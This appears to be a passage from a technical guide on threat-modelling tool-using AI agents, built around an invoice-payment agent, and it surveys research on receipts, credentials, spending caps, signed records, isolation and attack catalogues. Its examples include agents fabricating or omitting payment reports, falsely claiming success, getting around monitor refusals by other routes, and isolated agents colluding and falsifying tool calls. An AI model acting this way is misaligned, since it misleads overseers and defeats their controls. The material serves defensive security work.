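The agent's report lists two payments that were never made and omits one that was. The report's total still matches the receipts, because the adversary chose the two false amounts to add up to the hidden payment. The report lists one more payment than there are receipts, which looks like a single mistake.

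The errors need different responses. The two invoices behind the fabricated claims must stay on the unpaid list so that the deadline alarm still works. A person has to find out who received the unreported 900 and whether anyone authorised it. If a claim and a receipt had the same invoice number but different amounts, the company would record one wrong result rather than a fabrication and an omission.

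Payments with an unknown outcome, such as those that timed out, belong on a separate list until the bank's records show whether they went through. The result is also reliable only if the runtime kept every receipt. If it lost two, the agent's two unmatched claims might be true, so the company needs separate proof that no receipts are missing.

### What a receipt can't show

A valid receipt doesn't show that the tool's output is true. If the vendor database returns a criminal's account number, the receipt accurately records a false answer. Basu and Maxwell both exclude tools that return false data from the threats their systems protect against. Truncated data causes the same problem without an attacker, because a report based on half the invoices matches a receipt for that half.

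A valid receipt also does not show that anyone wanted the action. The receipt for 950 paid to a stranger is genuine, and only the approval record or the payment policy can show that the payment was wrong. *Actions with Receipts* reports separately whether a receipt is intact and whether its content supports the claim, which helps keep readers from treating a valid signature as proof of the whole statement.

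The agent's reasons are even harder to check. In Gupta's design, the agent is asked to explain any suspicious action, and the system signs the explanation. The signature proves that the agent gave this explanation at this time, but an adversary can get an invented explanation signed. Receipts can sometimes disprove a reason. If the agent writes that it paid because the account matched the vendor's record, but there is no receipt for a lookup, the reason is false. Even if the lookup happened, the agent may have paid for another reason. A manager should act on a stated reason only when the facts in it are available elsewhere, such as a discount written into the purchase order.

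Finally, receipts cover only what passes through the component that signs them. Maxwell notes that the protection fails if the agent also has a command line or another connection that bypasses the proxy. If the invoice agent emails a clerk to ask for a manual transfer, the runtime has a receipt for the email but not for the transfer.

### Checking the bank instead

The company can also check the result directly instead of relying on the agent's account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' claims with the final state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of all failures ended with the agent claiming success. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the share was 3%. Independent checking may have discouraged false claims, but Advani cautions that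 the telecom tasks differ in other ways.

Having another language model read the conversation was a poor substitute for checking the database. Reviewers who looked at the 10% of conversations that the best judging model rated most suspicious caught 13% of the false successes. A simple classifier based on word patterns caught 72%. But rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the result of both methods in roughly 20–25% of cases, so neither is a safe defence against an adversary who chooses the words. Advani recommends checking the final state directly where the stakes are high.

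For the invoice company, the simplest such check is the bank balance. In the example with twelve claims, the balance would fall by 4,000, as the agent reported. A balance is a total, so one error can hide another, and a customer's payment can hide a theft.

The bank's list of transactions is much better. It would show the two missing payments, the unreported 900, and the clerk's manual transfer, for which the runtime has no receipt. Its main weakness is that a payment still on its way may not appear. It also doesn't show whether the agent followed the rules, so a payment that reached the right supplier without approval would look normal. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on a related benchmark, in which 27–78% of the runs scored as successful broke a required procedure.

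Some claims leave no final state to inspect, so the best evidence depends on the claim.

| Claim | What receipts can show | What the final state can show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid a supplier 900 | The runtime sent the payment and the bank accepted it | The transaction appears on the bank's list |
| The agent read every invoice | Which invoices the reader returned | Nothing, because reading changes no record |
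| The agent warned a supplier | The mail service accepted the message | Nothing the company can see, unless the supplier replies |
| A manager approved the payment | The approval service returned a yes | The approval is on file, with the manager's name |
| The agent made no other payments | No other payment went through the runtime | No other transaction appears on the bank's list |

For payments, the company can compare the agent's form with the receipts as soon as the agent finishes. If they differ, the likely cause is a false report. Once the transactions appear on the bank's list, the company can compare that list with the receipts. A mismatch there points to a fault in the runtime, a false reply from the bank service, or money that left by another route.

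## Bounds on the list and what each one assumes

A bound is a stated limit on what the adversary can do, and it holds only under stated assumptions about the rest of the system. If the agent had every tool, unlimited money and the company's signing keys, the list of harmful calls and reports would be endless. The invoice agent has five tools, so its table of deviations has five rows. It has no signing key, so the list can leave out forged receipts. If an assumption is false, the entries the company crossed off because of it go back on the list.

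| Bound | What it removes from the list | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool list | Calls to any other tool | The five tools keep the same arguments and effects |
| Limited credentials | Actions that no credential within the agent's reach allows | The credentials are as narrow as the company thinks |
| Spending cap | Losses above a total | The counter is right, and money has no other way out |
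| Unforgeable signatures | Approvals and receipts that the agent wrote itself | The keys stay secret, and every component checks signatures |
| Isolation | Contact with other agents, files and networks | Nothing the agent can reach carries messages across |
| Measured model behaviour | Nothing, though it helps to estimate how often accidents happen | Future calls resemble the tests |
| Declared exclusions | Whatever the company chose not to analyse | Somebody else deals with it |

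### A fixed tool list

If the invoice agent can call only five tools, an analyst needs to consider only what it could do with those five. But someone has to enforce that limit, especially when another organisation supplies the tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) points out that a program connecting to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server accepts the server's tool list without checking it. An agent connected to an outside mail service in the most straightforward way gets every tool the service offers, possibly including one that deletes all messages. The paper proposes that the company enforce, on its own side, a closed list of permitted tools for each server.

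A closed list of tool names is not enough, because a tool can keep its name and gain new powers. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, a tool server that runs commands on a user's computer. One version of its command tool accepted a command and a time limit, and the next also accepted the name of a shell to run the command in. A policy written for one shell doesn't cover what the same text will do in another, but the update passed the usual test for a harmless change because every old call still worked.

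They examined 604 releases of 39 public servers and found 580 changes to tools' schemas that kept all old calls valid. Of these, 412 let the agent send something that the old schema would have refused, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that carries authority. None of the eight MCP clients and scanners they surveyed was known to ask for fresh approval in such cases, although they couldn't determine this for two of them. A few servers account for most of the serious changes, so these figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

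The company can store a copy of each approved schema and ask a person about changes. Asking about every change would have taken 1,197 questions for the tools in the study. Asking only when a change could give the agent new authority would have taken 645. Asking only when old calls stop working would have taken 617, but the company would have accepted all 412 changes that widened a schema without asking anyone.

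Comparing schemas cannot detect a change in a tool's behaviour if its schema stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) looked for such changes by sending identical inputs to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools changed their behaviour while their servers kept reporting the same version number, and the system's own check refused only three of them. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes how the program that runs a call can also change after the model reads the tool's description but before the call runs, for instance after a reconnection or a software update.

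The invoice company wrote its own tools, so the assumption is mostly about its own engineers. Nobody should be able to release a new version of the pay tool until someone has rechecked its row of the table. The company can check the bound by making one harmless call to each tool in a test account and comparing everything that changed with the recorded effects.

### Limited credentials

A credential is a secret, such as a password or an access token, that lets a program act on an account. If no credential the agent can get would let it close the company's bank account, the analyst can remove that action from the list. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) stresses that a withheld credential can't be misused, however well the agent reasons or evades detection. This bound should therefore hold as models become more capable, which is a good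 reason to prefer it to bounds that depend on the model.

The main assumption is that the credentials are as narrow as the company believes, but credentials often grant more access than needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. Agents also use privileges they don't need. In another study the paper cites, 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less powerful one would have done the job.

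Even a carefully chosen credential limits an agent only coarsely. OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may use your account, grants permission for a kind of operation. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that the service can't distinguish one permitted use of a token from another. A stolen copy of a token also works as well as the original. Credentials can therefore remove whole kinds of action from the list, but they can't replace the monitor's checks on individual payments.

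*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other places to narrow an agent's authority, including the data that a tool returns and the permissions that one agent passes to another. For example, if the vendor lookup returns a reference instead of the bank details, the agent can't leak them in an email.

This bound usually fails because of a forgotten credential, such as a password in a log file or a token left on the machine after a test. The company can search everything the agent's process can read for such secrets, then check with each service what they permit. It should also ask the bank for a list of everyone who can make payments from the account, because the company's own records would leave out any credential it had forgotten.

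### Spending caps

The invoice agent can pay out at most 5,000 a day, and a bookkeeper compares the books with the bank every three days. If the bookkeeper spots the theft at the next check and stops the agent at once, the company can lose at most

5,000 × 3 = 15,000.

The bound of 15,000 is useful because it holds whatever the agent does through the pay tool, including splitting payments, paying forged invoices and paying duplicates. But it assumes that the monitor counts payments correctly, which the monitor can't guarantee if it lets parallel calls read the same total. It also assumes that the pay tool is the only way to move money. If the agent can persuade a clerk to transfer 40,000 by hand, losses can exceed the bound.

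The timing assumptions can be written into the formula. Let C be the cap for any 24 hours, T the days between checks, d the days a payment takes to appear on the bank's list, and r the days between discovery and switching the agent off. Then

loss ≤ C × (T + d + r).

The delay d counts because a theft that starts shortly before one check may not be visible until the next. If each delay is one day, the company could lose 5,000 × (3 + 1 + 1) = 25,000. A counter that resets at midnight increases the possible loss. If the bookkeeper always checks at 9 a.m., the three days between checks include parts of four calendar days, so the agent could spend 20,000 even with no delays.

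Separate caps can also allow more spending in total than a company realises. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a policy language for agents and a monitor that counts used permissions. They wrote the monitor's core in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the use of each permission stays within its own quota. However, no quota covers the whole list. If the invoice company allows 5,000 a day for office supplies and another 5,000 for repairs, a supplier that sells both can receive 10,000 a day, and the three-day bound doubles to 30,000.

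Widening one permission so that it overlaps another can block legitimate work and also allow a forbidden action. In one of their examples, a task may delete object B once and object A once, under two separate permissions, and the monitor tries the one for B first. If someone widens that permission to cover either object, a request to delete A uses it up, and a later request to delete B fails. The agent can instead delete A a second time under the other permission, even though the task was only meant to delete it once.

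Shivakumar and colleagues are unusually clear about what their proofs take for granted:

- **The company declares every tool's effects correctly.** In one test, a tool that handled several items at once had declared fewer effects than it produced, and the monitor let through a deletion that nobody had declared.
- **Calls arrive one at a time.** Their software uses a lock to ensure this.
- **A failed call still uses up its quota.** The monitor can't always know whether the failed call did something, so this is the cautious choice.
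- **The Python code around the core runs exactly the call that the core checked.** The proofs don't cover that code.
- **The policy contains every rule that matters.** The monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote.

Missing rules are hard to notice. The paper's example policy lets an agent send the public parts of a report to Alice. The first version required public text and Alice's address, but didn't require the text to come from the report. When the researchers replayed calls from earlier trials, five calls with unrelated text got through. They added a rule about where the text came from, which stopped all five. They still needed another rule to block text from other documents that the agent had put through the same cleaning step.

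Tests of ordinary work won't reveal a cap that has become too loose. When Shivakumar and colleagues raised the limit on sending the report from one to two, every legitimate workflow still succeeded, but the agent could also get a second send approved and carry it out. After each change to its policy, the invoice company should confirm that the monitor still refuses the first payment over the cap. It can also keep the agent's money in a separate account that holds only a day's allowance, so that a broken counter can't expose the rest of the company's funds.

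### Signatures and Proof of Execution

Cryptographers call a signature scheme unforgeable if an adversary who can obtain signatures on messages of its own choice still can't produce a valid signature on any other message. For the invoice agent, such a scheme removes payment messages that the monitor never checked and receipts that the runtime never issued from the list. Harmful messages that the monitor would sign stay on the list, because the definition already assumes that the adversary can obtain those signatures.

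A signed record can therefore be perfectly valid while the company's money is gone. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to state exactly when a valid record can be trusted. In their design, the agent proposes an action, a gateway allows or refuses it, an "effector" carries it out, and a recorder signs an entry for each step and links it to the one before. A contract states what the agent may do and until when. Checking software accepts a record if it is well formed and passes five tests:

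1. A current contract authorised the task.
2. Every effect has its own approval from the gateway, and the approval covers that effect.
3. No effect follows a refusal.
4. The signatures are valid, and the entries are in their original order.
5. The stored inputs match the ones the record declares.

These tests concern the record, while the company cares about what happened in the world. Rhodes and Kang's main theorem limits the chance that an adversary produces a record that passes even though one of the promised properties is false:

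chance ≤ δ + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Here δ is the chance that an adversary breaks the cryptography, by forging a signature or by finding two texts with the same digest. It is negligible with good cryptography. The other three terms stand for failures in how the company set up the system.

| Term | What goes wrong | Example at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| ε_tc | An effect happens without an entry in the record | Somebody pays a supplier with a forgotten bank login |
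| ε_dep | A step uses an input that nobody declared | The monitor reads an exchange rate that the record leaves out |
| ε_clock | The recorder's clock runs backwards | An expired contract looks current |

Security papers often leave assumptions like these in the text, where readers can overlook them. Rhodes and Kang include them as terms in the formula, which makes it clear that strong signatures alone don't make the record trustworthy. But they give no values for the three terms, which depend on how well the company manages its credentials, software and clocks rather than on the cryptography. The theorem also has no error term for a stolen gateway or recorder key, because it assumes that both keys are safe.

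Treating these failures as probabilities suits accidents better than attacks. If one company in a thousand has left a payment credential where its agent can find it, ε_tc for that company is close to 1, not one in a thousand, because an adversary who has found the credential can use it at will.

The most useful part of the paper may be its explanation of how to make ε_tc small. When the invoice company compares the agent's claims with its receipts, it needs some assurance that no receipts are missing. Rhodes and Kang show that this follows if all the credentials are in the right place. Applied to payments, the argument runs as follows:

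1. Only the bank service holds a credential that can move the company's money, so every payment has to go through the bank service.
2. Before each payment, the bank service sends an entry to the recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgement.
3. Nobody else has the recorder's key, so nobody can fake the acknowledgement.
4. Every payment therefore has an entry, and the entry is older than the payment.

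If the agent held a copy of the bank credential, step 1 would be false and the agent could pay without leaving an entry. Keeping credentials away from the agent therefore helps keep the record complete, as well as limiting what the agent can do. Even a complete record will contain a payment that never happened if the bank service crashes after step 2, so the company still has to check the bank's list.

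Rhodes and Kang of AlphaBitCore built a prototype and ran 10,000 trials of each of two kinds of attack on it, skipping the gateway and altering records. The checking software rejected every attack and accepted every genuine record. They acknowledge that this result follows from the design and only confirms that the mechanism works. None of the attacks involved a stolen key or a forged signature.

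The invoice company can test its signatures by changing one digit in a signed payment message and confirming that the bank service refuses it, then checking that the service also refuses an unsigned message. The company should also list every person and program that can read the signing keys. If the list is long, a signature is weak evidence of who sent a message, even if the mathematics is sound.

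### Isolation and the meaning of a refusal

Isolation keeps an agent away from files, networks and other agents. This removes every entry that needs one of them and lets the analyst study each agent separately. Suppose the company also has a travel agent that can browse the web. If the two agents can exchange messages, the invoice agent can pass confidential prices to the travel agent, which can post them on a website. The list for either agent then has to include the tools of both.

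"Isolated" can describe very different barriers. In Agenra, an ordinary feature of the Python language is meant to limit the agent to a few approved functions. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that this feature doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that can run its own code in the same process could therefore use functions that weren't approved.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that write new tools for themselves as they work. A new tool changes what the agent can request but brings no new permissions. The runtime checks the agent's authority when an operation touches a file, a program or a remote service. Zhang's warning about refusals applies to any monitor. A refusal shows only that the system denied one particular action, and the agent may have had another way to get the same effect.

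The paper's treatment of Git, a program that stores versions of code, shows how an agent can get around a refusal. Agent libOS has its own checked operations for Git and can refuse to send code to a remote server. But if the agent also has permission to run a general-purpose program, that program can start Git itself, with all the rights of the user's account, and the code could still leave. Similarly, when the monitor refuses a payment of 4,000, the log doesn't record an email asking a clerk to make the transfer. A company that treats refusals as proof of safety is counting only the attempts that the monitor checked.

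The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested the assumptions that separated agents stay separate and that an agent's transcript shows what it did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. It also reports that roughly 7% of about 1,300 transcripts contained small-scale falsified tool calls.

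Neither assumption held, even at one of the best-resourced AI companies. The figures come from a single incident during hacking tests, so they are weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would do the same. But the incident does show that a plan to isolate agents is not evidence that they are isolated. The share of falsified transcripts may be too low, because METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found cases that its automated search had missed.

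A company can check isolation by placing a harmless marker, such as a random number, in one agent's files and searching for it in everything the other agents read. It should also list every service that two agents share and check whether one agent can leave anything there that the other can see. Both checks need repeating when somebody adds a service, since the new service can connect two agents that previously shared none.

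### Measured model behaviour

Suppose the company runs 300 tests in which an invoice contains planted instructions, and the model ignores them every time. If the model's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

A perfect score in 300 tests is compatible with a failure rate of about 1%, or about 100 failures in 10,000 calls of the same kind. When the number of tests is large, this upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

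| Independent tests without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in 10,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | About 2,200 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

The first row matters because safety results often rest on very small samples. Agent libOS was safe in all 12 of its main runs with a real model. Even if these had been independent samples of ordinary work, they would be compatible with a failure rate of 22%. They were three runs each of four prepared tasks, all with one model. The paper's result of no unauthorised effects out of 119 comes from scripted actions, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Zhang warns readers not to treat either result as a general rate.

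Tests can easily fail to be independent. If the company writes 30 malicious invoices and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 tests, but the model may respond the same way to all ten versions of an invoice. In the worst case, the 300 tests are only as informative as 30, and the bound rises to about 9.5%.

An adversary who adapts is a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests, and an attacker doesn't pick inputs at random. With a failure rate of 1% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who has found an input that works may be able to reuse it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, make the same point about using a model as the reference monitor. If it correctly refuses forbidden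 requests 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. They suspect that nobody can build provable defences on such a component.

Measurements also go out of date when the model changes. *Ajar* (2026) measures how much unnecessary authority a defence leaves open. It computes the share of unneeded calls that the defence allows, weighted by harm, and the share of needed calls that it allows. In tests of five defences, the first figure varied with the model that made the decisions, and even between runs on identical input. The ranking of the defences was much steadier when the researchers changed the tests. Such measurements may therefore be better for choosing between two defences than for promising a maximum loss.

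The share of ordinary tasks completed is also needed, because two of the defences left agents with almost the same amount of unneeded authority, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of their ordinary tasks with one than with the other.

None of this justifies removing anything from a list that assumes an adversarial executor. The company can still use good test results to estimate how many accidents to expect and how much work the bookkeeper will have. Each result should include the model's version, the date and the number of separate cases it is based on, and the company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

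### Exclusions and who has to deal with them

Every threat model excludes some attacks. Excluding an attack doesn't make it less likely, so the exclusion is safe only if someone else has agreed to defend against it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where nobody has. Under MCP's specification, a person should be able to refuse a tool call. Both the server that provides the tool and the host, the application in which the agent runs, can ask for confirmation, but each can rely on the other to do it.

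Yao and colleagues examined 1,000 projects from the official MCP registry and estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits, 32 had no approval step by default. When the researchers paired destructive tools with host applications, no person had to approve the call in 60.7% of the pairs.

Enabling every host to pass on the server's questions would achieve little, because most servers never ask, and 56.7% of the pairs would still have no approval. If hosts asked about every tool not labelled as harmless, the share would fall to 5.4%. These figures are for default settings, which a company can change. On these figures, the job of asking belongs to whoever configures the host.

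The papers behind the other bounds exclude several things that an invoice company can't ignore.

| Exclusion | What can still happen | Who has to deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Covert channels | The agent leaks a key through the timing of its notices | The owner of the key and the team that runs the tool runtime |
| Denial of service | Suppliers go unpaid | The finance staff who can pay by hand |
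| Wrong but permitted decisions | The agent pays 950 to the wrong supplier | The manager who sets the limits |
| False data from a trusted source | The vendor records hold a criminal's account number | The person who approves changes to those records |
| What a recipient does with a message | A supplier forwards confidential prices | The person who decides what suppliers may receive |

**Covert channels** are hidden ways of sending information, such as the code based on the timing of payment notices. Agenra's guarantee about private data doesn't cover timing, and fixed sending times only slow the leak. It is better for the owner to keep the secret where the agent can't read it, and therefore can't leak it. The invoice agent doesn't need a 256-bit key.

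**Denial of service** becomes easier as the other bounds become stricter, because an adversary can use the company's refusals to stop its work. In Agenra, failed calls count towards an agent's quota, so the agent can use it up without achieving anything. Attacks can also ruin a task without breaching any rule. In trials with a Qwen model and an earlier version of the policy, attacks caused 15 unauthorised sends in 20 runs without a guard and none with Agenra. In both cases, the agent completed only 5 of the 20 deliveries, compared with all five when nobody attacked it.

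The finance staff therefore need a way to pay urgent invoices without the agent. The adversary can exploit this route by delaying a payment and then emailing a clerk to say it is urgent. A clerk should pay by hand only after the deadline alarm shows or the supplier confirms that the payment is due, and should get the account number from the vendor records.

Responsibility for **wrong but permitted decisions** is the hardest to hand over, because every technical control has worked as intended. Rhodes and Kang note that if a contract authorises a harmful action, their system will certify it as valid. Zhang's runtime likewise can't stop an agent from doing damage that its permissions allow. Only the people who decide what to permit can change this.

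The spending cap determines how much money that decision puts at risk. With a daily cap of 5,000 and a check every three days, the manager is accepting a possible loss of 15,000, or 25,000 with the two one-day delays. If that is too much, daily checks would reduce the 25,000 to 5,000 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 15,000, and also lowering the cap to 2,000 would reduce it to 6,000. Somebody should write down the accepted figure next to the manager's name, and do the same for every other exclusion. The simplest check is to ask each named person what they would do if the excluded event happened tomorrow, since an exclusion has no owner if that person has never heard of it.

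## Testing the list and its bounds

The invoice company now has a table of 30 cells, each with at least one harmful message or report, and a set of bounds on what the adversary can do. A reviewer has to check whether the defences work as the company believes and whether the table leaves anything out. The reviewer should be someone who didn't write the table, because people tend to test for the attacks they already had in mind.

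### An outcome for every attack

Each attack in the table needs one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What it means | What the reviewer asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | A component outside the agent stops the harm | The component, the bounds it depends on, and a test in which the attack failed |
| Detected | The harm can happen, but somebody finds out in time to limit it | Who gets the alert, how soon, and how much the company can lose first |
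| Accepted | The company has studied the harm and decided to live with it | The largest possible loss and the name of the person who agreed to it |
| Excluded | The threat model doesn't cover the harm | An owner who knows about it and has a plan |

One cell can contain several attacks, and each should have its own outcome. Otherwise a company might mark a whole cell "prevented" because it has one good defence.

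OpenClaw's published threat model lists the current defences, remaining risk and some recommendations for each threat. Its entries on execution threats rate two of the remaining risks as high, but they omit the last column, which names the person who accepts the risk. For instructions planted in fetched content, the advice is to limit the agent's tools and sandbox so that an attack can do only the damage "you accept". That leaves the decision to whoever installs the software, which is reasonable for a public project, but a company that installs it still has to record the name of the person who accepts the risk.

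A low attack success rate doesn't count as prevention. OpenClaw cites a public contest in which prompt injection worked 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting only attacks that the agent both carried out and concealed. According to the same entry, attackers who adapt still succeed more than 80% of the time against state-of-the-art defences.

The company should record which bound prevents an attack instead of marking the attack "not applicable". For example, if the invoice agent can't hand work to other agents, the company should record that the isolation bound prevents attacks on delegation, so that somebody reconsiders those attacks if the isolation ends.

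### Comparing the list with known attacks

The invoice company derived its list from the agent's messages. Public catalogues start from attacks that people have carried out or demonstrated, so checking the list against them can expose gaps.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, released its current list of ten risks for agents in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) connects most of the entries to real incidents. The table shows where each risk falls in the invoice company's threat model.

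| OWASP entry | Nearest part of the invoice company's threat model |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | The assumption that an adversary chooses every message |
| Tool misuse | Harmful valid values, repeated calls and badly timed calls |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The bound on credentials |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The fixed tool list |
| Unexpected code execution | Malformed inputs |
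| Memory and context poisoning | Nothing, if the agent keeps notes between tasks |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | The bound on isolation |
| Cascading failures | False reports that another agent relies on |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Misleading approval requests and reports |
| Rogue agents | The assumption that an adversary chooses every message |

The entry on memory reveals a gap in the company's diagram, which has seven kinds of incoming message but doesn't include notes the agent saved earlier. If an engineer later adds a memory feature, an invoice read on Monday can influence a payment on Friday, and anybody looking for the cause wouldn't think to check Monday's invoices. The adversarial executor could already send the harmful payment, so the list of payments doesn't change. But the notes are a new store the agent can write to, and confidential prices can stay there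 until a later task sends them out.

The second catalogue is *ATLAS* (2026), which the research organisation MITRE builds from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security teams. Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics, which are the aims an attacker may have at each stage, such as reconnaissance or stealing credentials. Under each tactic are techniques for achieving it, which MITRE labels feasible, demonstrated or realized according to how well established they are.

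MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists several techniques specific to agents, including sending data out through a tool call. Zenity, a security company that helped write these techniques, describes this one as hiding the data in the tool's inputs during a seemingly legitimate action. The invoice company had listed emails and payment amounts as the two ways private data could get out. Zenity's description suggests checking the inputs of the other tools as well. If the company rents its vendor database from another firm, for example, every lookup sends that firm whatever the agent writes in the name field.

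ATLAS also arranges attacks in stages, while the company's table treats each message separately. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A company with limited time could start its testing with those techniques. MITRE (2026) has also worked on playbooks for imitating attacks in such tests, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

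The third catalogue, *Agent-Fence* by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, is similar in scope but includes measurements. It defines 14 classes of attack, from prompt injection to "denial-of-wallet", which means running up the owner's bill. The adversary can reach the agent only through channels meant for outside information, such as web pages, tool results and shared memory. The researchers tried the attacks on eight agent designs, all using the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and counted a security break when the record of a run showed, for instance, an unauthorised tool call or a corrupted goal.

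Across the attacks, breaks occurred in an average of 29% of runs with LangGraph and 51% with AutoGPT. Denial-of-wallet had the highest average of any class, at 62%. These figures may be unreliable because the paper's results conflict. It marks direct prompt injection as breaking all eight designs in at least 30% of runs, but reports an average below 20% for the same attack. The 14 classes are still useful as a checklist. In a smaller experiment on two of the agents, turning off lasting memory reduced breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%, which is another reason to add memory to the company's diagram.

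The derived list is better than the catalogues at finding harm that depends on the company's own rules. No catalogue could contain the dishonest supplier's five payments of 960, because that attack depends on the company's approval limit of 1,000. None of OWASP's ten entries or AgentFence's 14 classes is named for an agent that leaves a bill unpaid, or for one that reports a completed payment as failed so that somebody approves it again. An analyst could place the unpaid bill under ATLAS's tactic "Impact", which includes disrupting business processes, but that heading is too broad to suggest a test.

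Broad headings also make it easy to overestimate how much a match covers. A company could tick "tool misuse" after blocking payments to strangers and never consider duplicate payments. The reviewer should therefore match each catalogue entry to specific attacks in the table and check their outcomes.

### Exploring every state with a model checker

Tests cover attacks that somebody thought of, whereas a model checker explores every state that a simplified version of the system can reach. The analyst writes down a starting state, the actions that can change it, and a property that must hold in every state. The program then applies every possible action to every state it reaches. If the property fails in any state, the program prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample.

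Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, applied this method to five protocols that agents use to call tools or work with other software. One was MCP, and another was A2A, which lets agents delegate tasks to each other. Their adversary controls the network, like Dolev and Yao's saboteur, and has three further moves:

- It can plant instructions in a tool's output.
- It can forge a description that claims more tools or powers than an agent has.
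- It can pass on wider permissions than it received.

They checked eleven properties. One is that an agent can give another agent only permissions from its own original set:

delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

Another requirement is that closing a session cancels its credentials. A counterexample can be short: an agent opens a session and receives a credential, the session closes, and the credential still works. Zheng and Zhang label every action as either part of the protocol, a harmless outside event, or an attack, so a reader can see that this sequence needs no attacker.

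A property can itself be too weak. Zheng and Zhang want every operation to leave an audit record, but their formula requires only that there be at least as many records as messages. The formula would still hold if the software recorded one payment twice and another not at all. A person has to check that each formula matches what the company wants, because the model checker can't.

Zheng and Zhang found 33 violations of the eleven properties across the five protocols. Some break a protocol's own rules, while others reflect a missing feature. MCP's specification requires servers to clean their tools' output, but its reference software didn't do so at the time of the study. A2A's specification has no rule on how far an agent may pass on its permissions. Some counterexamples may also result from a mistake in the model or ambiguous wording in a specification. To separate these cases, Zheng and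 Zhang replay counterexamples against real software. They ran 42 such tests but are withholding full details while disclosure to the developers continues.

They also modelled five ways of connecting protocols or servers, with 21 properties in total, 20 of which failed. In one pattern, an action that needs a person's consent under one protocol goes through another protocol that doesn't require it. The invoice company could create the same problem by connecting its two agents through a shared messaging service. If the travel agent can pay for bookings without approval, the invoice agent can ask it to "book" something from a dishonest supplier. Each agent's table would look complete because the attack requires both agents.

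The figure of 20 out of 21 probably exaggerates the danger for a careful company. According to Zheng and Zhang, none of the protocols has security rules for the software that connects it to another protocol, so a model based on the specifications contains few protections to test. A company can add its own rules to the connection and run the model again.

A model checker can finish only if the model is small enough. Four yes-or-no facts describe the invoice system's state. Two of them, whether an invoice is paid and whether it has an unused approval, are tracked separately for each invoice, so each invoice has four possible combinations. The other two, about the daily cap and confidential data, multiply the total by four. The model therefore has 4³ × 4 = 256 states with three invoices and 4²⁰ × 4, or about 4.4 trillion, with twenty.

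Zheng and Zhang therefore used two or three agents and two capabilities. They point out that any violation found within these limits is valid, but finding none doesn't show that a larger system is safe. For example, the attack that breaks the daily cap with ten simultaneous payments needs at least two payments under way at once, so checking a model that handles one payment at a time would find no violation of the cap.

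The checker can't detect anything the model leaves out. Zheng and Zhang exclude timing attacks, so their method wouldn't find a secret key encoded in the timing of payment notices. Their results also apply only to the versions of the protocols they modelled.

### Breaking one part at a time

Fault injection means breaking part of a system to see what happens. Kaynar and colleagues did this when they cut off tools' results to study fabricated answers. It is especially useful for systems with several security checks, since the checks can all work and still let an attack through.

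Zheng and Yang's CONTINUITY gives an example in which a gateway signs its approval of a payment of 5,000 to a merchant identified by a nickname. An adapter then replaces the nickname with the attacker's account number and signs the result, and a permit service issues a permit for the altered payment. The last check before the bank finds a permitted tool, a valid signature and a permit that matches the payment, so the attacker gets the 5,000.

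Every signature is genuine, but no component checks whether the final account belongs to the merchant that the gateway approved. CONTINUITY closes this gap by requiring a trusted directory to sign a statement linking the nickname to the account number. The adapter can't forge that statement, but a mistake in the directory would still send the money to the wrong account.

To test the whole system, Zheng and Yang defined 32 classes of fault, such as a lost record of where a value came from, an expired permission or a route around the final check. They put each into four settings: office email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents. With 20 variations of each, this makes

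32 × 4 × 20 = 2,560 attacks.

The tests used no language model. The test software wrote the harmful request or corrupted record directly, so a defence could not appear to work just because a model had refused.

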